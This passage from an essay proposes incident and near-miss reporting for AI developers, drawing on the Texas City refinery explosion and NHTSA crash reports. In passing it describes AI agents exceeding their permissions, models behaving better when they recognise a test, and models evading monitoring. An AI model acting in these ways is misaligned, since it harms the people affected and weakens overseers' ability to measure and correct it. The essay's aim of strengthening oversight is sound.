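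Even these limits are too optimistic, because uses of an AI model are not independent trials. Every copy of a model has the same flaws. If the 300 trials were 10 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model responds to a scenario much the same way each time, the test is closer to 10 trials. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. And an attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards can use it thousands of times in a day, so incidents can suddenly become frequent after a long period without any.

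Most uses also give a model no opportunity to cause a disaster. Suppose a developer records three million runs without an incident, but only 300 of them gave the model the passwords it would need to break into another company. The developer can then conclude only that the risk of a break-in is below about 1% when the model has those passwords. Counting all three million runs would make the risk seem to be below one in a million. Developers must collect this evidence again for a new model with new abilities.

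### The refinery with its best injury rate

One response is to count smaller accidents, in the hope that a firm with few of them is unlikely to have a disaster. An explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack open to the air, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, everyone who died was in or near the contractors' trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the process area.

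In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that the injury rate was the "best ever", according to the 2007 investigation by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a US federal agency. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might also be the best ever.

Other figures were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process-safety tasks that the refinery completed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible for these tasks said the decline followed BP's 2003 decision to stop using the figure to calculate bonuses.

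The injury rate mostly measured *personal safety*, which concerns accidents, such as falls, that usually hurt one person. The explosion was a failure of *process safety*, which means controlling dangerous materials and energy. A refinery can reduce falls with better handrails while its pipes corrode. Consultants who surveyed staff shortly before the explosion reported that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts".

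BP executives considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. OSHA also focused on workplaces with high injury rates, and the CSB concluded that this had reduced attention to less frequent but catastrophic accidents, according to CBS News.

BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety. BP also tracked some more relevant figures but did not understand or accept that they were warning signs. Its audits focused more on whether the required management systems existed than on whether they worked. BP combined the results of different refineries before they reached senior managers, which made it harder to see that one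 was in trouble.

Texas City is a single case, and people studied it closely because the refinery exploded. The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries it reviewed, so BP could not have used the warning signs to predict which one would have a disaster, or when. The warning signs were still good reason to repair equipment and finish overdue work.

An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by using counts of rude answers and factual errors to measure safety. These problems are frequent and easy to measure, and customers care about them, but a developer could halve them without making its models harder to steal or making it easier to stop an agent that is attacking another company.

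### Counting leaks before explosions

After Texas City, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the steelworkers' union to write a standard for measuring process safety. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) says that public reporting of process safety by companies and individual sites had been "extremely weak or non-existent". The union took part in most of the meetings but withdrew in 2009, before API published the standard in 2010.

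API's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts events into four tiers. *Lagging indicators*, such as the number of leaks, count failures that have already happened. *Leading indicators*, such as overdue inspections, show whether the firm is maintaining its defences. The last column of the table below gives invented equivalents for AI developers.

| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
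| 1 | A leak with greater consequences | An agent breaks into another organisation, or a thief copies a powerful model |
| 2 | A leak with lesser consequences | An agent exceeds its permissions and does minor damage |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as a relief valve having to open | One safeguard fails and the next one stops the agent |
| 4 | Poor operating discipline or management, such as overdue inspections | Overdue fixes, or alerts that nobody has read |

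The lower tiers are useful partly because they contain more events. Suppose a developer has 4 serious incidents one year and 8 the next. If the underlying risk stayed the same, 12 incidents would still split at least this unevenly between the two years about 39% of the time. But a rise from 40 near misses to 80 would almost certainly reflect a real change, either in the risk or in how well the developer looks for near misses.

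Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting. Each company defines its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4 and uses them internally. Aviation makes a similar division between accidents and near misses.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the public sees the rarest events rather than the most informative ones. ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* reports that the CSB accepted the standard but found that it put too much weight on events too infrequent to drive improvement, and counted too few of those that could give early warning. The CSB also thought that the published figures would not let regulators or the public judge individual sites or many of the companies.

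### Five figures for an AI developer

An AI developer could report figures in all four tiers. Each count needs a denominator, since a developer whose agents do ten times as much work should expect more incidents.

| Figure | Denominator | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incidents, in which an agent acts outside its limits and affects real systems | Hours that agents spend with access to real systems | Call incidents software bugs, or add hours of harmless work |
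| Near misses, in which something stops the agent before it does damage | The same hours | Look less hard, or make alarms less sensitive |
| Safeguard failures | Planned attacks on the safeguard by testers | Choose easy attacks |
| Time to detection | All incidents known to have happened, including those that outsiders found | Start the clock late, or leave out the slowest cases |
| Overdue fixes | All known faults, grouped by severity | Extend deadlines, or close faults without fixing them |

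A developer's rate of incidents per hour of access can fall without its agents becoming safer. Suppose the agents cause 10 incidents in 100,000 hours of work on real computer systems, a rate of one per 10,000 hours. If the developer adds 900,000 hours in which agents only summarise documents and cause no incidents, the rate falls to one per 100,000 hours. The developer would therefore have to report separate rates for different kinds of access, such as reading files, changing code and sending messages outside the company.

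Customers should see a developer's longest time to detection as well as its median. If a developer notices nine incidents within an hour and the tenth after 11 months, the median is no more than an hour, but the average is more than 800 hours. Such long delays do occur. The gap that Anthropic found in its misuse filters had lasted 11 months. Time to detection also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so a developer that notices only the most obvious attacks may appear very quick.

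The share of known faults whose fixes are overdue may be the most practical figure to report first. A developer already needs a list of known faults, and it can find out whether it is repairing them without waiting for a disaster. Outsiders could check the figure by choosing some supposedly fixed faults at random and trying to exploit them again. It would also reveal the unannounced fixes that Casper and his co-authors couldn't count. But a developer that searches harder will find more faults and may fall behind in fixing them, so it should report the number of new faults alongside the share overdue.

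### The firm that finds its own incidents

All the counts except planned attacks depend on how well the developer looks. Suppose two firms use their agents equally, and firm A is both safer and more careful:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents the firm found and reported | 80 | 10 |
| Share found | 80% | 5% |

Suppose developer A has 100 incidents and detects and reports 80 of them, while developer B has 200 and detects and reports only 10. A reader who sees only the reported numbers would think that A has eight times as many incidents as B, when it has half as many. If B then buys better monitoring and detects half of its incidents, its published count rises from 10 to 100. A manager at B who expects bad headlines therefore has a good reason not to buy the better monitoring.

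Outside testers could estimate the missing number by staging harmless incidents without warning the staff who monitor the agents. If they stage 100 at each firm, A should notice about 80 and B about 5. Dividing the reported incidents by the share of staged ones that the firm noticed gives

A: 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100, and B: 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200.

B's estimate is rough because a firm that notices 5 of 100 staged incidents could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 2% to 11%. B's total could therefore be from about 90 to 600. The test would show that B misses most of its incidents, though it might not prove that B has more of them than A.

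Staged incidents may also be easier to notice than real ones, especially if a model is trying to avoid detection, so the testers would have to keep changing their methods. Even so, publishing the detection rate next to the incident count would let readers credit B for improving its monitoring and would make A's 80 incidents look much less alarming.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American regulators already collect safety outcomes from companies that use AI in vehicles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains the rules and offers the reports for public download, with each company named. By contrast, California's planned totals for AI incidents will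 be anonymous.

The order separates cars designed to drive themselves from those with driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road. Companies must report more kinds of crashes for self-driving cars, including some that only damage property. They must report the most severe crashes within five days and others monthly, even if they haven't yet verified them. They can ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential, including the written account of what happened.

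But companies don't have to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes and another reports 20. If the first drove 30 million miles and the second drove 4 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 5. A reader who saw only the published counts could easily pick the wrong company as the safer one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argues that the data aren't good enough for valid statistical comparisons. Carmakers have an interest in saying so, but NHTSA gives a similar warning.

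Mileage data would not make companies' crash counts fully comparable. NHTSA also warns that a company whose cars automatically send it detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, just as firm A reports more incidents than firm B. Self-driving cars tend to record a lot of data, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash.

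AI developers similarly differ in how much they can learn about incidents. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what the model does. One that lets customers download the model may learn about an incident only from a customer, a victim or the news, so a low incident count from that developer would be very weak evidence of safety.

Changes to reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of less severe property damage in self-driving crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises another change, under which companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed. Either change could lower the number of reported crashes without preventing any. If California widened its definition of an AI incident, the number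 of reported incidents would rise even if safety stayed the same. Officials would have to publish figures under both definitions for a while to keep the trend readable.

The crash reports are still useful because investigators can act on a pattern without knowing the crash rate. If several cars with the same software hit stationary fire engines, NHTSA can look for a shared defect even if it doesn't know how many miles the cars drove. Consumer Reports, which has long tested cars, supports extending the programme for three more years. Individual reports could also help investigators find faults in AI systems well before anyone can fairly rank the developers.

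### Test scores as a substitute

Because catastrophes are rare, developers might instead report how their models behave in tests. The number of trials is known, researchers can give several models the same test, and they don't have to wait for someone to get hurt. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence about safety.

A test score, like a crash test result, measures an outcome only under test conditions. It can reveal weaknesses in a model, but it doesn't measure how often people later misuse it. Even a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may help someone who phrases the request differently.

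Unlike cars in crash tests, AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. If so, running more tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias in the results.

Evaluators also have limited time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI to test Astra for five working days but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A bad score after four days is still worrying, but a model may score well only because the evaluators ran out of time.

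A developer can also easily raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in a well-known test. The model can learn to refuse those questions without becoming safer elsewhere. Keeping some test questions secret and replacing them often would help.

Developers could report incidents as well as test scores, which would make both more useful because readers could compare them. Suppose a developer estimates from tests that an agent exceeds its permissions once in 10,000 tasks, but the company's records show that it happens once in 1,000. The tests then underestimate the rate tenfold, and readers should trust the developer's tests less for dangers that have never occurred. Matching rates would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the tests can predict a catastrophe.

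### Who would act on the figures?

Business customers are the most obvious readers of these results. Unlike households with only one water supplier, many businesses can switch to another developer's model, and a large bank could write a maximum detection time into its contract. But the bank mostly wants to protect itself, so it has a strong reason to ask about leaked customer data and a much weaker one to pay extra for protection against a pandemic that would hurt everyone.

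Insurers could use the figures more directly, if they agree to cover AI at all. They can't work out how much to charge for a rare disaster from a clean record, so they would need to look at the developer's defences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the nuclear industry which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on their whole approach to managing risk, and not only on whether they meet the legal minimum. Figures on overdue fixes and failed safeguards would help insurers judge AI developers in the same way, though insurance for the largest disasters would still be limited.

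Courts could use the figures to decide what counts as reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board. Tugboats commonly had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. If published figures showed that one developer detects most incidents within an hour using affordable monitoring, a rival that takes a month would find it harder to argue that nothing better was possible. The rival's lawyers would therefore have a reason to oppose publishing its detection time.

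Investors responded to mine-safety notices, and they might respond to AI incidents that could bring lawsuits or delay a product. They would easily understand a single serious incident, but a fund manager would probably need expert help to interpret a change in the rate of safeguard failures.

Employees understand the figures best and may have seen the problems first. Consultants at Texas City had never before seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophes among the workers closest to the equipment, but those workers couldn't make BP spend more on repairs. Skilled AI researchers may have more influence, because they are hard to replace and competitors want to hire them. A comparison with other developers could strengthen their case to managers, much as comparisons with peers seem to have motivated Pennsylvania's surgeons. The figures don't have to be published for this, so developers could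 start exchanging Tier 3 and 4 figures privately, in a way that competition law allows.

Regulators are the most important audience for results about catastrophic risks, because they can act on behalf of people who have no contract with the developer. They can also see confidential reports of near misses, send testers to measure detection rates, and investigate a single alarming report without waiting for a trend. AI developers would mostly report what they had found themselves and judge it against limits they had largely set themselves, so publication alone is likely to achieve less than it did for mines and water suppliers.

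The first figures to improve would probably be those for frequent events. As with the mines, researchers couldn't tell from these figures whether disclosure had prevented a disaster. Fewer minor incidents would lower the risk of a catastrophe only where the two share causes. A developer that learns to notice a misbehaving agent within minutes could stop a small break-in and perhaps a very large one. But faster detection might do nothing to stop a customer from using a model to design a pathogen, so the developer would need separate figures for the safeguards against that.
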